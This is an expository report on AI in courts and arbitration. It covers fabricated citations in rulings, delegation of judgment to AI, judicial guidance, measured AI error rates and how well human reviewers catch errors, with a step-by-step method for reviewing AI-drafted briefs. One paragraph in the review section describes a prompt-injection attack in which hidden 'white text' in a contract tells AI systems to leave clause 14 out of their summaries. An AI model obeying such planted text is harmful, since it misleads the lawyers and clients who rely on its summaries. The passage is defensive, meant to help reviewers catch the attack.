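Sometimes a decision that relies on a false citation is invalid for another reason. Broughton (2026) reports that a commissioner at *South Africa*'s labour arbitration body relied on a judgment that didn't exist when letting six former Post Office employees pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Labour Court criticised the apparent use of unchecked AI, but it treated the ruling as void because the Post Office was under business rescue, a protection for companies in financial trouble that barred the claims.

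In the United States, the best-known cases involve judges who signed rulings other people had prepared. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew faulty rulings in July 2025 and later explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley. Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity for drafting. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

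In *Shahid v Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case from the same summer, the trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. Judges in many US courts routinely ask the winning side to draft an order, so an AI's answer can reach a judge even if nobody at the court has used an AI tool.

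### Delegation that leaves no trace

False citations exposed the problem in all these cases. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no false citations. A judge could ask a program who should win, confirm that every case it cites is real, and sign a judgment that looks like any other.

A judge who checks the citations comes closer to making the decision personally, but that may not be enough. As with a lawyer's motion, the judge can't tell from the draft alone what was left out, which might be the losing side's best argument.

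The secrecy of deliberations makes delegation harder to prove. Sheehan treated secrecy as a reason to forbid delegation, but it also keeps the parties from seeing the prompts, notes and earlier drafts that could show who did the reasoning. The losing company in the Reynolds case found out about the assistant only because the arbitrator billed for the assistant's time. Chatbot use may never appear on a bill, so courts may miss judges and arbitrators who delegate carefully.

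Requiring arbitrators to tell the parties beforehand which tools they intend to use, and for which tasks, would help because the parties could then object or set limits. The parties would still have to trust the arbitrator to keep to those limits, much as they already trust arbitrators to read the evidence.

### An AI arbitrator with a human at the end

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitrations, introduced an openly AI-led procedure in November 2025. As Milo describes it, the AI arbitrator handles low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. It reviews the parties' submissions and summarises them, the parties check the summary, and it then drafts an award for a trained human arbitrator to review and finalise. The human contributions belong to different levels:

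| Step | Human contribution | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The AAA limits the service to certain disputes | It decides what the system may be used for | Human-in-command |
| The parties agree to use it | They accept the procedure for their own case | Closest to human-in-command, but only for that case |
| The AI summarises the submissions | The parties check the summary for accuracy | Human-in-the-loop if the process waits for their approval, human-on-the-loop if silence counts as approval |
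| The AI weighs the arguments and drafts an award | None until the draft is ready | Human-out-of-the-loop for this step |
| The award becomes final | The arbitrator reviews and finalises it | Human-in-the-loop |

The parties are well placed to check the summary because each side knows its own case and will notice a missing argument. This addresses a weakness of ordinary AI drafting, where the reviewer may not know what the program left out. But checking the summary can't reveal a mistake in how the AI later applies the law, so catching that depends on the arbitrator.

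The arbitrator receives a proposed answer before having to form one, the reverse of the order in the Reynolds case. An arbitrator who then goes back to the submissions, tests the losing side's argument and is prepared to change the result is still deciding the case, but one who only corrects the spelling is adopting the draft.

Consent probably makes this procedure much safer from challenge than the secret use of a chatbot. Sheehan's reasoning starts from the procedure that the parties chose, and here they chose an AI draft. But they also chose review by a human arbitrator, so an arbitrator who approved awards without reading them would still depart from the agreement. Litigants in court have less freedom to agree to this, because a judge's authority comes from the state, not the parties.

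### What guidance for judges requires

Official guidance generally lets judges use AI but leaves the decision and the responsibility with them. Senior judges in England and Wales updated their guidance in October 2025. The announcement, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), stresses judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name. The guidance warns about hallucinations and bias in training data, and tells judges to keep private information out of public AI tools. It also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff, which is sensible given what happened in Neals's and Wingate's chambers.

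Personal responsibility determines who must answer for a bad judgment. It doesn't show that the judge made the decision, because a person can take responsibility for a text that someone else wrote. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which Sheehan quotes, no judge may delegate the decision to an assistant or a computer program, regardless of their capabilities.

The Supreme Court of India has proposed binding rules, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026). They would take effect on dates set by the Chief Justice of India and the chief justice of each High Court. They would apply to courts, tribunals and commissions that decide cases, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). The rules would allow AI to help with tasks such as case management and hearing lists, but Regulation 20 would forbid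 using it to reach judgments, set sentences or decide whether a witness is credible. The court invited comments until 20 June, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft on 24 November.

The Indian draft is unusual in requiring a "Human-in-the-Loop" by name for all adjudication. A judge's signature alone could satisfy that requirement, but the draft also bars any outcome reached "solely on the basis of AI-generated information, data, or analysis". A judge who reads an AI summary and an AI draft, agrees with both and signs would be in the loop, but would seem to break this second rule. To comply, the judge would need to rely partly on something other than AI output, such as the hearing or the original evidence.

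*AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) reports that South Africa's judiciary was still completing a draft AI policy in early October 2026, after concerns about governance and data security. Meanwhile, Opperman's division of the High Court trains its acting judges and warns them not to rely on AI for citations or case summaries, though the warning didn't prevent the errors in the school case, if AI caused them.

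### Whether assistance is safer than replacement

All this guidance assumes that a judge with an AI assistant is safer than an AI judge, though some legal scholars doubt that this is always true. The assumption is attractive because it seems to offer a compromise in which the court gets some of the speed of AI and a person remains answerable to the parties.

They begin with the possibility that the judge will come to rely on the assistant. If the judge accepts nearly every draft, the machine is in practice deciding, but the public still believes that a person is. The court may also have tested the tool less thoroughly than it would have tested a replacement, because it expected the judge to catch mistakes. The parties then get a decision from a system that nobody would have trusted to decide alone. The parties might have been better off with an openly automated procedure that had a clear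 legal basis, published error rates and an easy route to a human judge.

Experiments, including those on risk scores, can measure how often judges would defer in this way. The EU's AI Act reduces one part of the danger by treating most tools that help judges apply the law as high-risk, even when a judge always has the last word. The argument shows only that assistance can be worse than replacement. Assistance is better if the judge catches even some of the machine's errors and the tool is at least as good as the one that would have replaced the judge.

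The type of assistance matters. Some tasks, such as transcribing a hearing, can be fully separated from the judge's work, so the judge doesn't need to reason alongside the program. A summary is more delicate because the program selects what to leave out. A program that answers a legal question about the case or drafts the judgment has done part of the judging, and it is hard to tell afterwards which part was the judge's. The scholars who doubt the value of assistance would give AI the separable tasks and have courts decide openly whether a person or a machine should do the rest.

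English judges get useful help from AI, as Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, described in a speech reported in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). A judge first writes the judgment in the normal way. An AI tool then suggests details to remove so that readers can't identify the people involved, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Some judges found that it flagged combinations of harmless-looking facts that could reveal a name. Birss also uses AI to check his own drafts for inconsistencies and has clarified some passages as a result, though he doesn't always agree with its suggestions.

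In this arrangement, the judge decides before the AI starts work, so there is little danger of the judge adopting its answer. The judges also have two secure systems, which reduces the risk of leaking confidential deliberations. The parties seem to lose nothing and may well get a clearer judgment.

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for letting AI write the first draft. Human judges are inconsistent and have biases of their own, and a party who waits two years for a ruling suffers an injustice. Reynolds's award was still his own even though a trainee wrote the first draft. A judge who has heard the evidence, reached a provisional view and told the program what to write is doing much the same thing, and could spend the time saved on the difficult points.

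Some supporters of AI drafting go further and say that only the text should matter. They argue that nobody can observe a human judge's thinking either, so the parties have no grounds for complaint if an AI's reasons are as good as a judge's. The usual reply is that having to give reasons limits what a judge can do. A judge who can't find a lawful justification for the preferred result has to abandon it, even if the preference came before the reasons. A program that can write a persuasive judgment for either side removes much of that limit, because the judge no longer finds out how hard the wrong answer is to justify. This seems a good reason for judges to work out at least the decisive steps themselves.

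The reviewer's experience also matters. In *Beyond “Human in the Loop”*, Schlegel, a judge who has often used the phrase, now worries that technologists take it to mean any human will do. An experienced judge may sense that a fluent draft has misunderstood how a type of case usually unfolds, but a new judge who has learned from such drafts has less to compare them with.

Even experienced judges may be unable to supervise these systems alone. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines what happens if European courts make the judges who use a high-risk tool responsible for overseeing it under the AI Act. After considering judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that the task is too much for them alone. One difficulty is that each judge sees only a few cases. If a tool consistently undervalues a certain kind of evidence, the pattern may appear only when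 someone compares hundreds of cases.

One proposal would require public bodies to justify in writing any decision to use an algorithm for serious matters, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and publish both for comment and approval. Before using AI drafts, a court would have to show that its judges find errors in them. A court that couldn't show this would have to limit the tool to separate tasks such as transcription, or do without it.

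## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A human reviewer makes AI-drafted legal work safer mainly by finding mistakes, so the benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. Researchers have measured AI error rates much more often than reviewers' catch rates. The largest body of evidence on how legal decision-makers respond to AI advice concerns judges who receive risk scores. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, so the evidence has little to do with drafting.

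### How often legal AI is wrong

Error rates in tests from 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to two-thirds, partly because the tests count different things. The easiest error to count is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

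These figures are a minimum because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if no such case existed, or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. A real case cited for a rule the court never laid down would not be counted. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a lawyer has more to check even when the rate of false citations is low.

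Tools that search a body of law before answering still make mistakes. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight such systems on 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. The best one, which combined GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20% of its answers on the GDPR and 8% on the civil code. The weakest systems did so in nearly half of their answers. Models newer than GPT-5 are now available and may do better.

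Most of the bad answers contained only one or two bad claims. On the GDPR, the best system made 18 claims per answer on average, and only about 1.5% of them were unsupported or false. A reviewer might therefore read sixty or more sound claims before reaching a bad one.

The systems had particular trouble with questions that contained a false assumption. Suppose a lawyer asks when the two-year deadline for a claim expires, but the deadline is actually four years. If the tool's answer repeats the mistake, the lawyer will have trouble noticing it, because it was the lawyer's own.

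*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) and other recent papers still cite a 2024 evaluation in which commercial research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the evaluation didn't cover CoCounsel or Protégé, newer products for the same customers, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The risk remains, though, and *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a US federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the court papers had relied on a Westlaw AI tool for some statements and admitted not checking them.

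When a cited case is real, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether it supports the statement for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings. Models are known to be weak on dates. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), leading models were confidently wrong up to 31.7% of the time when Indian statutes had changed. Models also seem to find case law harder than legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator found that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes.

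Lawyers also make mistakes in legal research. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested four AI products and a control group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The lawyers used traditional manual research, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). They averaged 71% accuracy and the AI products between 79% and 81%, according to Vals figures reproduced on the website Xira. The products included ChatGPT but, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, none of the market leaders.

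The gap was wider in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which used GPT-5 to repeat an earlier experiment on professional judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges had done so in 52% of cases. The experiment had a correct answer, which many real disputes lack. But both results suggest that a reviewer may be more likely than the tool to get a point wrong. Such a reviewer can still be useful if the tool shows its sources, because checking an answer against a document is often easier than finding the answer.

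### What the count of court cases can and can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some rulings that judges may have prepared with AI. It leaves out every false citation that escaped notice and every one that an opponent spotted but the court never mentioned. The total number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

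The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools and doesn't think the overall total is very high. The decline may also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot. A judge can discover within minutes that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the argument.

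Many entries concern people who represented themselves. In those that involve lawyers, review failed because the responsible lawyer either didn't check the document or missed the error. Liu and colleagues report that some lawyers have told courts they had no time to check.

Encountering AI errors may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 Indian law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. But students who check more will find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first.

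### How judges respond to risk scores

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research, nearly all of it American, on judges who receive risk scores when deciding on bail, sentences or parole. Most of the scores come from simple statistical formulas based on facts such as age and criminal record. The scores are moderately accurate. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

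Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, people who received advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half had a serious risk of bias.

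The strongest evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a working court, by Imai and co-authors, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not others. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it, but their error rates on reoffending were not significantly different from when they didn't. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

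The judges would often have reached the same decision without the tool, so the 70% figure does not measure deference. A related analysis found that the tool's recommendations contained more errors than the decisions of unaided judges and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail. The judges avoided the tool's extra errors by departing from its recommendations, but they would have done about as well without it.

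In several studies, judges often overrode the tools, with mixed results. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant facts that it didn't, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, they tended to give black defendants longer sentences.

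Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges rely too heavily on the scores. In Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it. This is good evidence that judges don't simply do what a machine recommends, at least when its output is a number.

Findings on risk scores are weak evidence about how lawyers and judges treat AI drafts. A judge gets a risk score alongside the police report, the lawyers' arguments and the chance to see the defendant, and can ignore the score without doing any extra work. A judge who rejects a draft judgment has to write a new one. Researchers can also check many risk scores against what the defendant later did, but no later event shows whether a judgment was legally correct.

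### What experiments with legal reviewers have found

A Stanford experiment comes closer to ordinary legal review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Court lawyers in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each case and check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. The team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

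The team then built an assistant on the model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support the recommendation. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned each student to work with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly than those without it, and took about a quarter less time. The table shows how many defects in the creditors' files each group found, and how often each group correctly accepted a file without such defects.

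| Type of defect | Found without AI | Found with AI | Sound files accepted without AI | Sound files accepted with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 82% | 91% |
| Should have reduced the award | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 93% | 91% |
| Needed an amended claim | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 69% | 82% |

The improvement from eight to nine could easily be due to chance. The assistant's recommendations were right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. The assisted students usually noticed wrong recommendations, but they sometimes accepted one on a point that students without the assistant got right. On six of the seven requirements, the assisted students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

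The quotations probably helped people catch errors. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could check themselves made them less likely to accept it.

Court staff may do worse than the students because they have less than half the time and lack the students' standard checklist, although they have much more experience. The court rejected none of the 92 requests for judgment in the sample, even though six had defects that should have prevented judgment. An assistant might help these hurried staff more than it helped the students, or the staff might simply accept its recommendations.

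The students were checking yes-or-no recommendations against a file. There is much less evidence on how people review AI-drafted text. Worledge and colleagues summarise two related earlier experiments. In one, 59 law students who drafted documents with GPT-4 worked much faster, with little or no change in quality. In the other, 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Both experiments measured speed and quality, so neither shows what share of errors lawyers would catch in an AI-drafted brief.

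It is also uncertain how far a draft shapes the reader's own view. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an especially strong anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgments towards it, because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is an opinion piece on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. The claim is plausible, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list many experiments in which anchors influenced judges and jurors. But a draft that shifts a legal conclusion is a much more complex anchor than a number that changes the length of a sentence. Researchers could test the idea by giving lawyers the same file and draft, and asking half of them to write down their conclusion before they open the draft.

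A much larger experiment is under way in Pakistan's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it, but adoption alone doesn't show how well they check its output.

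### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is most dangerous with a human in the loop, particularly when the reviewer only has to approve a finished answer. Disagreeing takes more work than clicking to approve, because the reviewer has to find the right answer and perhaps defend it to a colleague. In the Stanford experiment, some students accepted wrong recommendations even though the supporting passages were on the screen.

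Time pressure also does the most harm in human-in-the-loop review, where nothing goes out until the reviewer acts. Unapproved work piles up, and the easiest way to clear it is to read less. A human-on-the-loop monitor can run short of time too, but the documents that then go out unread don't carry an approval falsely implying that someone checked them.

Rare errors create a different problem, mainly in human-on-the-loop work. People are poor at watching for something that hardly ever happens, and their attention drifts. A lawyer who monitors outgoing demand letters may see hundreds of correct ones, with nothing to do, before a wrong one appears. Improving the AI can make this worse, because the reviewer gets even less practice at finding mistakes. Fewer errors may still reach debtors, but the monitor will contribute less to preventing them.

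People who monitor a system can also lose situation awareness, or their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task and then made the system fail. People who had left more of the task to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. The main cause seemed to be the change from doing the work to watching the system do it.

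Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Wilson and colleagues explain that the loop in this term is mainly one of information. The problem can therefore affect someone who is on the loop and has full power to intervene. For example, a lawyer monitoring an AI system that is negotiating a contract might have to take over in the twelfth round. The lawyer can read the current draft but may not know that the system gave up a cap on liability in the third round in exchange for faster payment.

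Fluent writing makes errors especially easy to miss when a human in the loop reviews a long document. Lawyers often treat a clumsy paragraph as a sign that its author hasn't understood the law. An AI draft can read just as smoothly where its reasoning is weak, so the reviewer has to test each step of the argument instead of looking for clumsy passages.

An AI draft can leave out something important, such as a controlling authority. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls these errors of omission and concludes that a reviewer can find them only by repeating the research. It cites a New York judge who considers it a major problem when AI-generated filings ignore binding appellate decisions.

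Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. Their best agent, based on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer who receives that many false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings too.

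The people in command usually learn only about the errors that somebody found. If the firm's lawyers miss half of the mistakes in its demand letters, the quarterly report will list only the other half, and the partners may decide that the system is safe enough to handle larger debts. When humans are out of the loop, nobody reviews the letters, so every error the AI makes reaches the debtor.

### Whether people can do the job at all

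Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do more harm than good. These policies let an agency use an algorithm if a person oversees it, on the assumption that people can do this effectively. Green found no good evidence that they can. He argued that the requirement therefore doesn't prevent the harm, but reassures the public, helps to "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", and gives the agency someone else to blame when things go wrong.

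Some statistical evidence supports Green's doubts about human ability. Wilson and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and co-authors combined more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Where the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

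That comparison is demanding because a team can do better than an unaided person and still count as a failure if the AI alone would have done better than the team. A court that must keep a human judge may care more about whether the judge improves with AI help. The students in the Stanford experiment did improve, and performed about as well as the AI alone.

The studies of risk scores also complicate the argument, because judges followed the scores much less closely than they would have if oversight failed through deference to machines. Oversight can also fail because people override a machine for bad reasons, as with the out-of-state addresses and the longer sentences in Virginia. The randomised trial only partly supports Green. The judges didn't make the tool useful, but they avoided the additional errors it would have made alone.

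People therefore seem able to oversee AI reasonably well when the task is narrow, the evidence is on the screen and they have time to read it. There is much less reason to trust their review when they have a fluent twenty-page draft and no record of what the AI left out.

Green's point about legitimacy holds even if reviewers are fairly capable. A firm might justify a drafting tool by promising that a lawyer will check every brief, then give the lawyer only three minutes for each. At that speed, the lawyer's ability hardly matters. Lack of time also undermines review without AI. The Los Angeles court staff who let through all six seriously defective debt cases had too many files and no AI to defer to.

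## How to review an AI-drafted legal document

Few firms have time to check every AI draft thoroughly, so a firm first has to decide which documents need a lawyer's approval and which can go out while someone monitors them. A lawyer approving a brief works through a series of checks on that one text, while someone monitoring a thousand letters relies more on flags, samples and some calculation.

### Choosing the level for the document

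Six features of a document matter most:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- whether anyone could reverse it
- how many similar documents the firm produces
- how far the document departs from earlier ones
- whether a mistake would show on the page
- whether a particular person has to sign it

A document that requires a person's signature must have a human in the loop, because it has no effect until that person signs. A person should also approve a document before it takes effect if it could cause serious harm that nobody can reverse. High volume alone is a poor reason to skip this approval, but it becomes a better reason if mistakes are easy to correct, or if people reading every document would still miss many of them.

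Requiring a person to approve a draft does little to catch mistakes that aren't visible in the text, such as a relevant case missing from a brief, unless the reviewer also has the sources and the time to search them.

Singapore's Ministry of Law has published a flowchart for making the same choice. Its questions cover the consequences of the task, whether the output goes to courts, regulators or clients, and how easily someone could reverse or correct it. The ministry also advises lawyers to check drafts outside their own field more carefully, because they are more likely to miss a convincing mistake there.

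The table applies the six features to five kinds of document.

| Document | What decides the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Court brief | A lawyer must sign it, and missing authorities don't show | Human-in-the-loop |
| Negotiated contract | It may bind the client for years, and its terms depend on this particular deal | Human-in-the-loop for every draft sent to the other side |
| Standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | It repeats a form the firm has approved, and software can detect any departure | Human-on-the-loop, with a gate for departures |
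| Demand letter | It depends on the debtor, the debt and whose name is on the letter | Human-on-the-loop for undisputed company debts, human-in-the-loop for the rest |
| Disclosure review of a million documents | Nobody can read them all, but samples can show how much the software missed | Human-on-the-loop for discarded documents, human-in-the-loop for confidential legal advice |

For briefs, the signature may matter more to English courts than the use of AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed in February 2026 that lawyers need not declare AI use in court documents that name a responsible lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare them, so the choice of level of human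 involvement would hardly arise.

An NDA, in which the parties promise to keep information secret, is easier to monitor because its text barely changes from one deal to the next. Software can compare each NDA with the firm's playbook, a manual of the clauses the firm accepts and the fallbacks it will offer. If the other side adds unlimited liability, the software holds the agreement for a lawyer to review. The comparison won't show that the parties needed a different kind of agreement, so the firm should also limit the situations in which staff can use the NDA form.

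The demand letter is the hardest document to assign a level of human involvement. In the United States, the law on consumer debts can require more than monitoring. Whittemore's *Clomon v. Jackson* describes a 1993 appeal about a collection agency that wrote to a million people a year under the name of its part-time general counsel. Nobody at the agency reviewed the letters or the debtors' files. According to LexPlug's *Christ Clomon v. Philip D. Jackson*, a lawyer breaks federal law by authorising such letters without personally reviewing the file or making a professional judgment about the debt, because the letters falsely imply that a lawyer was involved.

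A US firm that puts a lawyer's name on letters to consumers therefore needs a lawyer to properly review each file and approve the letter before it goes out, even if its software rarely makes mistakes. The same law doesn't protect companies, and mistakes in letters to them are usually easy to correct.

Garfield.Law is an English firm that uses AI to pursue debts of up to £10,000. When it launched in 2025, its co-founder Philip Young told Legal IT Insider (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*) that he was checking everything and would later move to "risk-based sampling". The system can't propose case law, which removes one major source of error. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in April 2026 lawyers were still checking the documents the firm's language models created, and that clients also approved every document before it went out.

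A firm that starts with a gate builds a record of errors on which it can base any later change. DoNotPay, which sold an "AI lawyer" to consumers, had no such record. The Federal Trade Commission (2025), a US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had neither tested the service against human lawyers nor hired lawyers to check its quality, and DoNotPay had to pay $193,000.

### Reviewing with a human in the loop

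Suppose a lawyer has to approve a twenty-page brief drafted by an AI system. Most of the checks below apply to any brief, but their order matters more when the draft is already complete and well written.

| Step | What it catches | What software can share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form a view before reading the draft | An answer to the wrong question, or a conclusion the reader would otherwise drift into | Organising the file, without showing the draft |
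| 2. Confirm that every authority exists | Invented cases and mismatched references | Nearly all of it |
| 3. Read each authority for the point cited | Real cases that don't support the argument or are no longer good law | Finding the passage and any later decisions |
| 4. Check quotations, facts and figures against the record | Altered quotations, wrong dates, wrong sums | Matching text and redoing calculations |
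| 5. Look for omissions and adverse authority | Missing cases, facts and defences | Running further searches |
| 6. Test the reasoning | The wrong legal test, or a conclusion that doesn't follow | Suggesting objections for the lawyer to weigh |
| 7. Record who checked what | Checks that nobody did | Logging names, times and versions |
| 8. Sign | No new errors, but it fixes who approved the text | Blocking the filing until the record is complete |

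To form a view, the lawyer reads the claim and the main documents, then writes down what the client needs, the best ground for it and the other side's best reply. A few lines are enough. At this stage the lawyer also questions any assumption that went into the prompt, since the program may simply have repeated it.

A study of document review shows why it helps to write the view down. Robert Keeling and colleagues at the US law firm Redgrave had an expert classify documents without seeing an AI system's answers, then showed him its reasoning on 151 close calls. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert changed ten of his answers and moved another six to "borderline". No second expert reviewed the changes, so nobody knows whether the AI's reasoning had corrected his mistakes or merely persuaded him. But the researchers could see what had changed because he had recorded his first answers.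 A lawyer's note makes changes visible in the same way, and each departure from it is a point to check again.

**Confirming that authorities exist.** Software can look up each reference faster and more reliably than a tired lawyer if it searches a database of real cases. Asking a chatbot whether a case exists does not replace this search. The lawyer then searches for any references the software couldn't match and removes those that can't be found.

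The lawyer needs to read enough of each cited judgment to know whether the passage relied on is part of the court's decision, a dissent or just one side's argument. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns that AI models' answers about the law often rely heavily on American and historic material, so an English lawyer should check the country and date first. Links to sources save time, but Cameron cites the e-discovery expert Maura Grossman's point that a citation shows only that the program looked at the right document, not that it understood it.

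This step takes most of the time. If the brief cites twenty cases and each needs ten minutes, the step will take the lawyer more than three hours. An AI system that writes the brief in five minutes saves drafting time, but it doesn't shorten this step.

**Checking against the record.** Software can compare a quotation with its source letter by letter and add up the invoices again. The lawyer still has to open the underlying documents, as the judicial guidance tells judges to do. One reason is "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see. An opponent could use it to hide an instruction in a contract for AI systems to leave clause 14 out of their summaries. A lawyer who checked the brief only against such a summary would not notice the omission.

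**Looking for omissions.** The lawyer has to search again, starting from the note made at step 1 instead of the draft's headings. Useful places to look include later cases that cite the main authorities, and letters in which the other side has set out its defence. A different research tool can help if the lawyer asks it to argue for the opponent. No search proves that nothing is missing, so the lawyer has to decide how long to search based on what the client could lose.

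To check the draft's reasoning, the lawyer writes the legal test for each conclusion in one line and the facts that meet it in another. If the second line is hard to write, the draft probably has a gap that its prose hides. Another AI system can suggest objections, but some will be wrong, and a system built on the same model that wrote the draft may miss the same problems.

A useful record of the review is specific, for example "A. Khan read cases 1 to 14 on 3 March; J. Reed recalculated paragraph 22 from invoice 118." Singapore's courts expect lawyers to be able to explain how they verified AI output if a judge asks. The record should also identify which version of the draft was checked. If someone later has the program shorten the brief, it may reword a quotation or drop a qualification, and the changed passages need checking again. Whoever signs the document should have done the checks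 or read the record of them.

For contracts, the steps change slightly. There may be no cases to look up, so in steps 2 and 3 the reviewer instead checks that every definition and cross-reference points to something that exists and matches the agreed terms. The main omissions to look for are whole clauses, such as a cap on liability, and a playbook is a good source for a list of expected clauses. A judge can follow the original order when reviewing a draft judgment, though in the EU a tool that drafts judgments is high-risk, while one that only polishes the judge's text can be exempt.

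### Reviewing with a human on the loop

A person monitoring a thousand letters can't take each one through eight steps. The main tools are flags, veto windows, samples and stop rules.

A flag marks a document for human attention. The debt-collecting firm might flag letters about large sums, letters to private individuals and any letter whose total doesn't match the invoices. LawFairy, another English firm built on AI, works on immigration cases. Its system applies the rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria, but flags cases where something must be evaluated, such as the credibility of someone's account. Sönke Lund, a lawyer interviewed by Thomas, warns that such a system may not detect when a case falls under an exception its rules don't contain, so flags can miss problems that nobody anticipated.

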